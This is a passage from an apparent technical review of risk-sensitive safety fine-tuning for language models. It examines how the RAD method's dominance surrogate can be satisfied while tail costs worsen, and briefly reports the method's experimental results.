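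Some methods apply the risk measure to the finished response instead of to each token. In 2024, Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse fine-tuning, which adds a static risk measure to reinforcement learning on language models. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods overlook that a model writes one token at a time. But when the harm depends only on the finished response, a static measure has an advantage, because its value doesn't depend on how the response's probability divides among the tokens.

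Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, also scores whole responses. It modifies Safe RLHF by replacing the limit on average cost with first-order stochastic dominance relative to the reference policy. This means the trained policy's VaR is no higher than the reference policy's at any level q, so the same holds for any weighted average of these VaRs, including the mean, CVaR at every level and the other spectral risk measures.

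Exact dominance is hard to optimise, so RAD uses a substitute. It requires

G = ∫ max(0, VaR_q(reference cost) − VaR_q(trained cost)) dq ≥ κ

where q runs from 0 to 1 and κ is a target that the developer sets. To estimate G, the training program samples responses from both policies, scores them with a learned cost model and compares the sorted costs. If three reference responses cost 1, 4 and 9 and three trained responses cost 0, 5 and 6, the differences are 1, −1 and 3. The negative difference counts as zero, so G is 4/3. The program uses a smoothed version of this matching to obtain a gradient for training.

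As the paper acknowledges, its measure does not by itself certify dominance. G counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose the reference always has a cost of 10, while the trained policy has a cost of 0 with probability 0.99 and 2,000 with probability 0.01. G is 9.9, which easily meets a target of 5, although the average cost has doubled to 20 and the worst case is 200 times as bad. Safe RLHF with an average-cost limit of 10 would reject this policy.

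RAD can give more weight to high-cost levels, but this doesn't remove the problem. If the weight covers only the worst tenth, as in CVaR at level 0.9, G is still 9, because most of that tenth improved from 10 to 0. A better substitute would keep the opposite gap, the amount by which the trained policy's costs exceed the reference's, close to zero. In the example this gap is 19.9.

The constraint allows this counterexample, but training may not usually produce it, because training that lowers most costs may well lower the highest ones too. RAD also pools costs across prompts, so even exact dominance would allow a policy to become more dangerous on one kind of prompt if it became safer on others.

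The RAD experiments used prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. RAD's developers report that its responses were more harmless than those of Safe RLHF and the initial fine-tuned model, with competitive helpfulness, and that it generalised better to HarmBench. RAD and Safe RLHF both constrain a learned cost, so comparing them tests the value of considering more than average cost more directly than comparing Ra-DPO with TDPO does. The comparison provides no evidence about nesting, because RAD compares only the costs of finished responses.
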